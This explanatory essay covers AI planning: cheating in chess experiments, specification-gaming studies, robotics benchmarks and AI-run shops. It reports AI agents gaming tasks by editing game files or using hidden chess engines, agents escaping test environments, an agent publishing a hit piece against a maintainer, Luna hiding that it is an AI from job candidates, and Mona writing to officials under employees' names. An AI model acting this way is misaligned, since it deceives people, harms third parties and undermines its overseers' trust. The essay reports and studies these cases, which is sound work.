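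Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, says the rates are approximate because developers often change their models without telling anyone. o1-preview cheated more often in early runs, but Palisade left those runs out of the results after the rate fell. Dmitrii Volkov, who led the study, suspects OpenAI had tightened the model's restrictions. He also thinks R1 might have succeeded more often with more time to think, but heavy demand had made its service unstable. OpenAI's newer models o1 and o3-mini never cheated, but *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* lists the even newer o3 among the models that did.

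### Why a chess program can't do the same

Stockfish couldn't have cheated in return, because a chess program can only make legal moves. Like AlphaZero, it can't change the board file and has no information that the file exists.

The language models could change the board file because they had access to it and knew enough about computers to find it. Palisade had given them a command line, and their training text had taught them how computers store information, so they could work out that the board was also a file. Without the command line, o1-preview could only have described how to make the change. AlphaZero's training had taught it nothing about files, so it would have kept playing chess even if it had been given a command line.

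The model wins if Stockfish resigns, and Stockfish resigns if its position is hopeless. The file determines the position, so the model can win by changing the file. It needs to know about computers to make the change and enough about chess to choose a position that Stockfish will evaluate as lost, so the trick is a cross-domain plan, although a very short one. It was still hard to carry out, since about five in six of o1-preview's attempts failed.

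As with the ravens, a trained habit could lead to the same actions as planning. o1-preview and R1 were among the first language models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, which often includes programming problems where changing files is a normal way to succeed. A model that had learned to change files whenever it got stuck might have done so here without working backwards from the win. o1-preview's note about winning unfairly is some evidence of planning, because it gives a reason for the change of approach.

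A model's notes aren't a reliable guide to its actions. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein so that a manager could assess its abilities. After the checking program had rejected seven designs, the model wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's submission, but it opened the colleague's file in its next action.

### The effect of reasoning training

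Researchers call this behaviour specification gaming, which means getting a high score in a way the developers or users didn't intend. Ladish says it happens because rewarding models for solving difficult problems trains them "to be relentless". *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested this idea in eight settings, most of them unrelated to games or code.

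In one setting, the model had to record confirmed sales on the last day of the quarter, but it could meet its quota only by recording an invalid sale, such as one somebody else had made. In another, the model had to summarise an article, but the file for that task was empty. The program that checked the answers looked only at their format, so an invented summary would pass. In a third, the model worked in customer service and could improve its ratings by sending the feedback link to friendly customers but not to angry ones.

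Every leading model in the study gamed the task at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did it most, and two Claude models did it least. To measure the effect of training, the researchers compared four pairs of freely downloadable models. In each pair, the second model was made from the first through reinforcement learning that improved its reasoning. The second model gamed the task more often in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. Increases of that size would raise a rate of 20% to between about 26% and 54%. The pair with the smallest increase is a weak comparison, because its first model had already learned from the written reasoning of other reasoning models. Without that pair, the smallest increase is 56%.

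The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Reasoning training uses many coding problems, so the models may have earned rewards for similar tricks during training. Or they may have learned an honest way of solving problems that leads to gaming elsewhere. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues can't tell which, because they had no access to the leading models' training records.

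Some of the increase may reflect greater ability. Before reasoning training, models sometimes couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to game them. Phan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with three newer models on tasks that each contained a hidden opportunity to cheat. The older models found fewer of these opportunities, which suggests that they were less able to cheat. They also used a smaller share of the ones they found, which the newer models' greater ability alone doesn't easily explain.

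### How much the set-up invited it

One objection to the chess experiment is that Palisade asked for a win that normal play couldn't produce and gave the models access to another way to win. If nobody had said that the files were off limits, a model could reasonably treat the task as a puzzle with an unusual solution. On this view, the models did what the researchers asked, so it is wrong to call it cheating.

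Malmqvist's *Winning at All Cost* (2025) shows how much the wording of the instructions can matter. He gave three models a written description of a tic-tac-toe game that they were certain to lose to a competent opponent. The description included the files that ran the game and a list of possible actions, including editing a file. No real game existed, so each model only stated what it would do. The table shows how often they chose to edit a file.

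| Instruction | o1 | o3-mini | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Aim to win | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Never consider a losing move | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Do anything to win | 28% | 62% | 36% |
| Be evil and aim to win | 11% | 75% | 48% |
| Always find a creative way to win | 63% | 80% | 81% |

Malmqvist reports overall rates of 17.5% for o1, 37.1% for o3-mini and 27.5% for R1. These averages are a poor guide to how the models normally behave, because half of the instructions encouraged them to win at any cost or by unusual means. (His figure of 77.3% for the "creative" instruction seems wrong, since the rates in his table average 74.7%.) When he told the models never to consider a losing move, they left the game in more than half their answers.

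o3-mini edited files more than the other two models here but never cheated in Palisade's experiment, so neither test seems to measure a fixed tendency. Malmqvist accepts that describing the files and listing the option to edit them may have put the idea into the models' heads. He also didn't give the problem to people, who might well have chosen the same trick.

Phan and colleagues tested the objection more directly. They repeated a 2026 chess experiment by Dean Valentine in which an agent could get help from a chess engine that the set-up left accessible. The original instructions described the test as a measure of the agent's ability to beat "current best-in-class chess algorithms", which is impossible by honest play. Phan and colleagues changed that sentence to ask about the agent's chess ability with other players, and changed nothing else. GPT-6 Astra used the engine in 18 of 20 games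 with the original sentence and in three of 20 with the new one. Claude Fable 5.1 went from six games to none. For these two models, the impossible request explains most of the behaviour.

Some models try to cheat even when they have a realistic chance of winning honestly. In CheatBench's own chess and Go games, the agent starts from a favourable position against another language model. Grok 4.7 still tried to get help from an engine in every game, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 93% of games, Astra in 25% and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. When Phan and colleagues added "Don't cheat!" to the chess instructions, Astra stopped completely, but Gemini 3.8 Flash still cheated in 87% of games, so it can't have been cheating because it thought the user wanted it to.

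The harness also affected the cheating rate. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 50% of the board games with its developer's own harness and in 94% with a general-purpose one. Phan and colleagues planted all these opportunities to cheat, so the rates don't show how often the models cheat in ordinary use.

Giving a model an acceptable way to fail can help too. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models to skip any task they couldn't do, the rate of invented answers in the empty-file setting fell to 7% for Grok 4 and below 3% for the other models. This worked less well on coding problems. Forbidding a specific trick also reduced gaming, but the researchers knew which tricks to forbid, and an ordinary user wouldn't know them all in advance.

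The objection is a good reason to doubt that o1-preview was misbehaving, but it has much less bearing on the model's abilities. Even if Palisade's set-up was an invitation to win by changing the file, a model could accept it only if it understood that the change would lead to a win. The tic-tac-toe study is weaker evidence of this ability because Malmqvist told the models which files they could edit.

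### An attack on a software maintainer

Phan and colleagues note that in the summer of 2026, agents under test escaped their restricted environments and attacked outside computer systems. Another incident that year happened outside testing and began with matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts that volunteers maintain.

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun offered matplotlib a small change to make some of its code run faster. Scott Shambaugh, one of the project's volunteers, closed the request. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes his explanation that, after a flood of poor AI-written code, the project began requiring a human who understood each change. He had also reserved the task for beginners, and had spent longer describing it than it would have taken him to do it. Willison (2026) reports that the agent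 responded with a link to a blog post it had written about Shambaugh. According to 404 Media, the post accused him of "gatekeeping" and claimed that he had rejected the code only because an AI had written it.

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh calls the post an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code. If he is right, the agent couldn't get its code accepted by programming, so it put pressure on the person who decided, like a player pressuring a referee. The attempt failed, and the maintainers later concluded that the speed improvement was too fragile to be worth having. But Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked to its post and not to his account.

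It is less clear how much of this was the agent's own idea. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program that defines an agent's personality in a text file. Both the agent and its owner can edit that file. Shambaugh thinks it is obvious that an AI wrote and uploaded the post, but he considers two explanations for why. The owner may have asked for the attack, or put an instruction in the file to retaliate against anyone who crossed the agent. Or the agent may have decided to attack on its own, following general instructions in the file such as to have opinions and be resourceful.

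Nobody had claimed the agent when Shambaugh wrote this. Its operator later came forward, which confirms that a person was running it but not that the person ordered the attack. Such cases call for caution because, as 404 Media points out, people had produced much of what looked like impressive agent behaviour on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

Shambaugh argues that it makes little difference whether the operator suggested the attack, because the agent was willing to carry it out either way and one person could run a hundred such agents. That is a fair point about the harm, but the answer matters a great deal for judging the agent's abilities. If the operator suggested the attack, a person connected the rejected code to the maintainer's reputation, and the agent only had to write a persuasive post. If the agent thought of it alone, it found a social way to pursue a programming goal,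 although an angry reply that followed from its personality file could look the same. Only a record of its instructions and intermediate steps could distinguish these possibilities.

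## Robots that plan in language and act with a body

The language models that edited a chess file acted by typing commands, which a computer carried out exactly. A typed command alone can't make a robot pick up a jacket. The robot also needs a system that turns the words into movements of many joints at once, and even then the jacket may slip.

Leading robotic systems divide planning and movement between two models (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025, *Butter-Bench*). A language model reasons about the task and decides on the next step. A vision-language-action model, or action model for short, turns that step and the camera images into movements.

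Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics uses this design. Parada (2026) announced the newest version in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* in November 2026. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* describes in much more detail how an earlier version works, and the division into two models has stayed the same.

### Packing a suitcase

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks a robot to pack a suitcase for a trip to London. With the user's permission, the planner reads the travel itinerary and a weather forecast to choose suitable clothes. It then sends the action model an instruction in ordinary English, such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage".

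The action model divides the instruction into pieces that take a few seconds each, such as picking up the jacket from the wardrobe. It can divide these further into simple motions, such as moving the gripper left or closing it. It writes these steps as text before it produces the motor commands. Meanwhile, the planner detects when the step ends and sends the next one.

This plan crosses domains because a fact about the weather determines which object the robot picks up. The planner is a language-model agent whose tools include web search and a body.

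Humanoid robots need a further layer of control. *CLIFT* (2026) describes a smaller Gemini action model that controls the Unitree G1 humanoid. The model sets target angles for the arms and hands, but gives the lower body only a speed and a direction. A separate controller, trained by reinforcement learning, turns these targets into commands for every joint and keeps the robot balanced. The action model issues 1.6 seconds of movement at a time and plans again only when that time is up.

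Grasps often fail, so the system also has to recover. In one test, a humanoid called Apollo was packing objects into a bag and was about to pick up a water bottle with its right hand when the bottle slipped and landed near its left. Without the planner's help, the action model generated a text instruction to pick up the bottle with the left hand, and the robot did so. A fixed routine would have sent the right hand back to where the bottle had been. However, the model may have learned such recoveries from similar accidents in its training data.

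The planner deals with larger failures by repeating a step or changing the plan. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes plans that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. That is long for a robot but much shorter than the weeks a tenant might spend replacing a boiler.

The two parts of Gemini Robotics exchange sentences, whereas Cicero's planning and negotiation parts could exchange only lists of Diplomacy orders. The robot's planner can therefore send the action model any instruction it can put into words, though in practice the robot is limited by what the action model can carry out.

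### How often the robots succeed

Google DeepMind measured all the results in this table and ran the factory test with two partners. A success rate counts only completed tasks, while a progress score also includes partial credit for partly finished ones.

| Task | Version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting car parts in a factory | 2.5 | 96% success |
| Precise insertion with a two-fingered gripper | 2 | 89.6% success |
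| Sealing a ziplock bag with a five-fingered hand | 2 | 40% success |
| Long tasks, planner and action model | 1.5 | often near 80% progress |
| Long tasks, action model alone | 1.5 | up to 44% progress |

The factory test took place on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026), an Apollo 2 robot took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and arranged them in trays in the order each car required. The head of Apptronik, which makes the robot, said the models had improved greatly over a few weeks of more training and then lost very little performance in the factory.

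A robot with a 96% success rate still fails one attempt in 25. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, quotes DeepMind's Kanishka Rao as saying that the remaining 4% will be hard to eliminate. Parada, who heads the robotics work, said developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in specific situations and a broad range of tasks. The factory result is therefore evidence of skill at one job the robot had practised, but little evidence of how it would do at an unfamiliar one.

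The two middle rows come from a DeepMind chart that eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2* describes in text. The average success rate on the five tasks that used a many-fingered hand was in the mid-forties, and DeepMind called such work challenging. A better hand can do more, but the model has many more joints to control. For version 2.5, Infobae reports success rates 30% to 100% higher than before in a laboratory evaluation of over 200 tasks. These are relative increases, so a robot that used to succeed at a task 40% of the time would now succeed 52% to 80% of the time.

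Demonstration videos are weaker evidence than any of these tests because a video of successes can't show how often the robots fail. *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'* (Bonk, 2026) describes one such video, made by Google, in which robots clear up rubbish and pick up watering cans.

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* tests how well its model's skills carry over to new conditions by varying the background and lighting, the wording of instructions, the objects and their starting positions, and finally the whole task and its surroundings together. The model did better than its predecessors on every kind of change, though the comparison somewhat favors it because some of them had trained on less data.

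Skills also transferred between bodies. A two-armed robot called ALOHA could do tasks that the developers had taught only to a different two-armed robot, and the reverse also worked. By version 2, the on-device action model could adapt to a new two-armed body, typically with fewer than 200 examples, according to Parada. AlphaZero showed no similar transfer, since its chess network was no use for shogi. But the robot still needs examples of the skill from at least one body.

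### Where long tasks go wrong

The eight long tasks tested the planner and the action model together. One was sorting rubbish, for which the planner had to search the web, and another was a nine-step task with blocks and a drawer. The developers ran the tasks with two planners: Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general language model, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a version of Gemini with extra training in reasoning about physical scenes.

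| Cause of failure | General planner | Planner trained for robots |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Ending a step too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| Movement failed | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

Most of the improvement came from better plans. Failed movements also became rarer, even though both systems used the same action model. This may be because the model received clearer instructions.

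If the 22% failure rate applies to each step and failures are independent, a robot that never recovered would complete a nine-step task with probability $0.78^9 \approx 0.11$. If it could retry each failed step once with the same odds, a step would fail both times with probability $0.22^2 \approx 0.048$. The robot would then complete the task with probability $0.952^9 \approx 0.64$, so the ability to retry would help far more here than a modest improvement in grip.

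A robot has to notice a failure before it can retry. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that the July 2026 planner could sort video frames into five bands of progress, from just started to nearly finished, with 57.4% accuracy. It was better at finding key moments, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of about a second. They also report that it can plan the next step while the robot is still moving, which removes the long pauses between steps.

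### Butter-Bench

Outsiders can check only part of this, because Google DeepMind offers the planner to any developer but shares the action models only with selected partners. It also limits the on-device version to "Trusted Testers" (Google DeepMind, 2026). Independent groups can therefore most easily test the planner on its own, as Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in everyday settings, did with Butter-Bench in October 2025.

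The company gave language models control of a small wheeled robot in an office. DIGITIMES identifies it as a TurtleBot 4, which uses an iRobot mobile base. The robot has no arms, and the models didn't have to work out fine movements. They chose from simple commands such as driving forward, turning, going to a coordinate and taking a picture, and could message people on Slack.

The overall job was to bring somebody the butter. Five tasks tested parts of it:

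- finding the delivered packages near the exit
- working out from the packaging which one contained butter
- noticing that the user had moved, and asking where they were
- waiting until the user confirmed taking the butter
- dividing a long route into shorter stretches

A sixth task required the complete delivery within a time limit.

People averaged 95%. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 40%, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 with 37% and GPT-5 with 30%. Sharrock and colleagues found that the models had most trouble with multi-stage routes and social understanding. Some turned on the spot until they became disoriented, and others left without checking that the user had the butter. Waiting for the user also accounted for most of the points that people lost. DIGITIMES lists other errors, including models driving down the stairs without accounting for their wheels.

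Poor motor control doesn't explain these failures. A model that can state that wheeled robots can't handle stairs still has to recognise the stairs in an image, keep track of the fact that it is on wheels, and connect the two before it drives forward.

Butter-Bench also suggests that extra training in physical reasoning doesn't help with every kind of physical task. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, the planner that had this training and halved the failure rate in DeepMind's tests, scored 27% on Butter-Bench, below the general Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two results are compatible because DeepMind compared its planner with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash and mostly tested handling objects, while Butter-Bench tests navigation and dealing with people.

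The scores are over a year old, and newer planners may do much better. DeepMind's recent work with people is mainly about avoiding harm. Hansen and Xu report that the July 2026 planner stops a humanoid when a person comes close and resumes when the area is clear. Infobae reports that safe completion of tasks near people rose by 43% with version 2.5, but that nobody outside the company has verified its safety figures. To stop for a person, a robot must know where the person is, but waiting for someone to take the butter requires some idea of what they are trying to do.

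### Why physical skill is harder to learn

Language models learned to write from an enormous supply of existing text. Robots had nothing comparable, because hardly anyone recorded the exact joint movements involved in tasks such as picking up a jacket. The title of *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) cites over 100,000 hours of real robot recordings, more than 11 years of continuous work. Video of people doing chores is plentiful, but it doesn't contain the motor commands a robot would need. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* presents learning from such video as a goal, and acknowledges that its model was no more dexterous than the previous one.

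Physical practice is also slow. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours. If one attempt at a grasp takes 30 seconds, a robot would need about 42 years to make that many attempts. A hundred robots would need about five months, and somebody would have to put the objects back after each attempt. Robots also can't undo some mistakes, such as breaking a glass, while a program that tests its own code can restore the old version instantly.

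Simulation helps with some of this. More than 90% of the test runs during the development of Gemini Robotics 1.5 were in simulation, and model rankings there closely matched those on real robots. For version 2.5, a language model generated thousands of simulated scenes from one real scene. But a simulator needs less accuracy to show which of two models is better than to teach a robot exactly how a ribbon folds.

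Contact is especially hard to simulate and to see. A small difference in friction or in how hard the fingers press can determine whether a bottle slips. People correct their grip by feel, usually without noticing. The G1 humanoid in *CLIFT* gets two camera images and measurements of its own posture, and the description lists no sense of touch. A robot with those inputs may not detect a weak grip until the bottle visibly moves, and by then it may have committed to another second of movement.

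An agent with poor dexterity could still get physical work done by hiring a person who can do it, but it would need to understand the job well enough to ask for the right thing.

### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun argues that more data and better hands won't be enough, because language models lack the kind of world model that planning requires. In his view, text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world because nobody needs to write it down. A child awake for 11 hours a day has had about 16,000 hours of experience by age four. That is less than a sixth of the hours in Xiaomi's robot recordings, yet the child is far better with its hands. LeCun concludes that children learn how the world works mainly by watching it and can then learn new skills from a few attempts.

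He also objects that small errors accumulate when language models write a plan one word at a time. If each word independently has probability $e$ of putting the answer permanently off course, an answer of $n$ words stays on course with probability $(1-e)^n$. With $e = 0.01$ and $n = 100$, this is about 0.37. He thinks a planner should instead predict the results of several possible actions and choose the best, as MuZero does in a game.

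The calculation is a weaker objection than it looks because it assumes that errors are permanent, and the robot that dropped the bottle corrected its error. The objection about imagined results is stronger, because an action model that writes "move the gripper to the left" may be repeating what usually comes next in its training data without predicting where the jacket will end up.

LeCun instead proposes a model that learns from video by predicting a compressed representation of what will happen next. Predicting every pixel would waste computation on unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of leaves. Meta built and released V-JEPA 2, which follows this principle, while LeCun worked there; the release was in 2025. The model first trained on more than a million hours of internet video without action labels. It then learned the effects of a robot arm's movements from less than 62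 hours of robot recordings.

To use the model, a person supplies a picture of the desired result. The model encodes the current camera image as $z_0$ and the goal picture as $z_g$. A search then looks for a series of actions $a_1, \dots, a_T$ that makes the following distance as small as possible:

$$\lVert F(z_0, a_1, \dots, a_T) - z_g \rVert$$

Here $F$ is the learned predictor, which gives the code of the scene those actions should produce. The robot carries out the first action, takes another picture and searches again.

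Meta tested this on robot arms in two laboratories without collecting any training data from those robots, and reported success rates of 65% to 80% at picking up unfamiliar objects and putting them somewhere else. This is good evidence that a model can learn something useful about physical actions from video and then plan with very little robot data. However, the tasks were much simpler than packing a suitcase, and Meta's researchers supplied pictures of the intermediate stages as well as the final one, so the model didn't have to plan the whole task itself.

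### The reply from robot builders

The Gemini Robotics results suggest one answer to LeCun. A picture of a packed suitcase is useful as a goal only after someone has decided what to pack, which for a trip to London depends on the weather there. V-JEPA 2 could not work out such a goal for itself, but language models are good at this part of the problem. With a language-model planner, the Gemini Robotics system made nearly twice as much progress on some long tasks as it did with the action model alone.

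Language models may also have learned more about the world than LeCun allows. Zhu points out that their training text is full of actions and consequences. A model that has to predict the next sentence after "she let go of the glass" learns something about what happens to dropped glasses. Zhu suggests that training through interaction can strengthen this knowledge. Gemini's robot models have also learned from images, video and robot movements, so an argument about systems that learned only from text doesn't fully apply to them.

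Butter-Bench and DeepMind's own tests both give reasons not to take this reply too far. General language models did badly at simple physical errands in Butter-Bench, and DeepMind's general planner failed 25.5% of the time because of a wrong plan or instruction. Extra training reduced that figure to 9%, which suggests that a language model could learn at least some of the missing knowledge. These results don't show whether the better planner had learned to predict physical events or just which plans tend to work. The theorem on world models doesn't answer that question for a system that still fails at many goals.

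The two approaches are also less separate than the argument makes them seem. Zhu describes three predictions that a single model could learn from the same recordings, where $h$ is what the agent has observed and done so far, $a$ is an action and $o'$ is the next observation:

- $p(a \mid h)$, which action to take now
- $p(o' \mid h, a)$, what the robot will see after taking it
- $p(a \mid h, o')$, which action led from one scene to the next

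An action model such as Gemini's learns mainly to predict actions, while LeCun wants a model that predicts the results of possible actions and searches for the best action. A model that could predict which action connects two scenes might learn more from ordinary video, because it could estimate movements that nobody recorded. Researchers are building "world-action models" that learn to predict scenes and actions together. In such a system, a language model could infer that a traveller needs a rain jacket, and a physical model could check whether the planned grip would hold the jacket before the robot's hand closed.

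## A shop and a café run by AI agents

An AI agent without a body can still get a room painted if it can find and pay painters. In April 2026 Andon Labs, the company behind Butter-Bench, opened a gift shop called Andon Market in San Francisco and put an agent called Luna in charge. Luna ran on Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.6. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna works through email, a phone line, the card and the shop's security cameras.

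No rulebook lists Luna's possible moves, so running the shop is closer than playing any game to what Arbital calls the real-world domain. Later that month, Andon Labs put a second agent, Mona, in charge of a café in Stockholm. Both businesses have served customers for months, but neither has made a profit.

### From a profit to a job advert

To make a profit, a shop needs goods on the shelves at prices people will accept, and an assistant to open the door. The goods have to come from suppliers and the shelves from a carpenter. To hire an assistant, the manager has to interview applicants, and to get applicants it has to advertise. Luna could write an advert at once, without completing any other step first.

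Andon Labs said its agent Luna quickly understood that it would need human staff, according to NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees*. Luna found painters on the business review site Yelp, instructed them by phone and paid them when they finished. It also hired a contractor to build furniture and put up shelves. Andon Labs hadn't listed these steps for it.

Luna interviewed about 20 people in video calls of 5 to 15 minutes, with its own camera off, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). It turned down physics and computer science students because they had no retail experience, and hired two full-time workers. It also arranged rubbish collection and had a security system installed.

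| Step | Kind of work | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Lease and permits | Social | Andon Labs |
| Concept, logo and choice of goods | Computational | Luna |
| Ordering from suppliers | Computational and social | Luna |
| Painting and shelving | Physical | Painters and a contractor, whom Luna hired |
| Job adverts | Computational | Luna |
| Interviews and choice of staff | Social | Luna |
| Employment contracts and payroll | Social | Andon Labs |
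| Rota | Computational and social | Luna |
| Prices and opening hours | Computational | Luna |
| Greeting customers and restocking | Social and physical | The two employees |

Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes the division of work at the counter, and bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report, covers the permits. Andon Labs formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay, so people at the company handle the wages when Luna cancels a shift.

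These arrangements are weak evidence of Luna's ability to plan, since a landlord needs a signature from somebody the law recognises. Andon Labs' supervision matters more. Its software continuously compares Luna's behaviour with the agent's instructions and alerts staff when Luna breaks a rule. Staff can then step in through Slack, a workplace messaging service. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson describes the arrangement as having zero human "decision-makers". That is an exaggeration if staff can overrule the agent, and it is hard to know how many mistakes they prevented.

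Luna passes results between domains. For example, a customer tells Luna over a corded phone what they want to buy, and Luna creates the payment on a nearby iPad. It is less clear whether Luna worked backwards from the goal of making a profit to the job advert. There are many guides to opening a shop online, and an agent following a checklist it remembered from them would have done much the same things in the same order.

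### Candles, closed days and toilet seat covers

Luna ordered too many kinds of scented candle. It had no sales records when it placed its first orders, so it had to predict what people in that neighbourhood would buy, and it predicted badly. A new human shopkeeper could easily make the same mistake.

The prices are harder to excuse. The German retail news site etailment reports that Luna charged $48 for Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, which normally sells for $25. Customers can check this on their phones in seconds. Backlund nevertheless told the Observer that Luna had done well at setting prices and handling logistics.

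Luna also scheduled too few people for a busy weekend, and changed the rota only after discussing it with the team. Another time it forgot to schedule anybody, and the shop stayed closed for three days. Luna knew the opening hours and who its employees were. It either didn't apply the opening hours to the rota, or did so once and then lost track, and the closure alone isn't enough to tell which.

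Luna made a stranger mistake when it ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff toilet and then listed them as merchandise. It may have lost track of why it bought them, which would be a failure of memory. Or it may have been clumsily trying to repair its plan by getting some of the money back, since two employees would never use 1,000 covers.

### The forgotten lateness policy

Soon after the shop opened, Luna wrote an attendance policy. According to Goryachev, a blogger, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a written warning, and repeated violations after that could lead to dismissal. One employee was then late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna didn't apply the policy.

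Andon Labs eventually asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and to consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissing the worker, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. LobsterBlog, which draws on a report in TIME, describes a less independent decision, in which Luna first recommended a formal warning and recommended dismissal only after a manager at Andon Labs asked a leading question.

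Accounts of the preceding months also conflict. Stan writes that Luna gave progressive warnings and arranged extra training but never took contractual action. According to etailment, none of the 27 documented late arrivals led to a warning. The 27 late arrivals may involve more than one employee, and a friendly reminder may count as a warning in only one of the accounts.

Forgiving somebody who is ten minutes late is reasonable, but the policy was meant to turn a series of small incidents into a decision, which requires the manager to keep count and remember what the count is for. Luna found the policy when somebody told it to look, but didn't look without being told. A notes file helps an agent only if something prompts the agent to open it at the right moment.

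By July Luna was running on a newer model, Claude Fable 5, but it had a similar problem. An employee wrote to say they would be half an hour late, then went silent and opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna recorded this as "no issue". It only needed to compare the message with what happened that morning, not remember anything from months before.

Petersson said that a human boss would probably have dismissed the first employee much sooner. The experiment didn't measure this, but it is plausible because the employee was late for nearly three-quarters of their shifts. Luna was lenient but not a safe employer. According to etailment, which cites Der Spiegel's website, Andon Labs had to intervene several times because Luna didn't reliably follow employment law unless the workers watched for violations themselves.

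### What Luna told job candidates

In some interviews, Luna did not mention that it was an AI. It told an Andon Labs employee that opening with this "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants", the Observer reports. When one candidate said that the camera was off, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face.

The closed days were a failure of ability, but here Luna had some model of what other people know and how they would react. Its prediction about the candidates was plausible. The failure was in using that prediction to get more of them to the end of the interview, because candidates have an obvious interest in knowing what kind of manager they would work for. Cicero's message filters similarly allowed it to be honest without being open.

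### The shop's accounts

Within weeks of opening, the shop had lost about $13,000. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders considered unlikely. LobsterBlog puts the remaining balance after about five months at $61,186. The shop had taken about $20,000 in sales, etailment reports, and Andon Labs owed Anthropic about the same amount for running the model that managed it.

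Sales of $20,000 over five months average $4,000 a month, or about $130 a day. Luna estimates that the shop needs about $500 a day to break even. The rent alone is $7,500 a month, so the shop would have lost money even if it had paid nothing for stock, staff or its manager.

The published figures are not quite consistent. Luna had earlier estimated monthly costs of about $14,300. With sales of $4,000 a month, the shop would have lost $51,500 in five months, before the cost of fitting it out, but the balance fell by only $38,814. Either the real costs were lower than Luna's estimate or the balance leaves some of them out. If it leaves out the AI bill, the loss was closer to $59,000.

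### Mona and the Swedish identity system

Mona, an AI agent, began running a café in Stockholm on 18 April, according to Business Today (2026). It ran on Google's Gemini and had a budget of just over $21,000. Its instructions were to run the café profitably, be friendly and easygoing, work out the details, and ask for new tools if needed, according to Republic World's *Human Barista, AI Boss?*, which carries an Associated Press report. Mona hired two baristas, who make the coffee and receive instructions from the agent on Slack.

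Mona soon ran into BankID, the digital identity system that Swedes use to sign contracts and deal with the authorities, which it couldn't use. tportal's *Kafićem u Stockholmu upravlja AI* describes how the agent looked for companies that didn't require it. Mona arranged an internet connection by email and got electricity from Vattenfall, a large power company. It asked people for help with business registration and tax filings, which required BankID.

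This is better evidence of backward chaining than anything Luna did while setting up the shop. Mona couldn't get an electricity contract the usual way, so it found another. A remembered checklist for opening a Swedish café would probably have listed BankID. But Mona signed with Vattenfall for three years without comparing prices. It needed electricity to run the café, and the café was meant to make a profit, which the contract may have reduced.

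Mona had less success with things it couldn't see. To get a permit for outdoor tables, it sent the police a sketch of a street it had never seen. They returned the application for changes, and Mona eventually got the permit. When it advertised for baristas, it offered candidates in-person interviews at the café, then corrected itself and switched to the phone. Some models in Butter-Bench made a similar error about their own bodies when they failed to account for being on wheels.

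Mona's application for an alcohol licence was more troubling. It wrote to officials under the name of an Andon Labs employee because it expected them to take a person more seriously. After a reprimand it promised to stop, but it soon sent another message under a different employee's name. Like Luna in the interviews, Mona made a plausible prediction about people and used it to mislead them. Mona may have forgotten its promise, or the promise may never have had much influence on its actions.

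### Eggs, tomatoes and pastries

In its first week of ordering stock, Mona bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the baristas objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes this from Andon Labs' own account. Fresh tomatoes were spoiling too quickly, so Mona ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas began displaying such purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

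Mona also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits. On some days it bought too much bread, and on others it ordered too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. In *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026), Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs explains that Mona forgets old orders once they drop out of the model's context window.

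That would explain the repeated orders for gloves, but not the tomatoes. Mona remembered that fresh tomatoes spoiled and correctly predicted that canned ones would last, but failed to predict how they would affect a sandwich. The eggs are a different case. A language model knows that people cook eggs, but to avoid the mistake, Mona would have had to connect that knowledge with the list of equipment in one particular kitchen.

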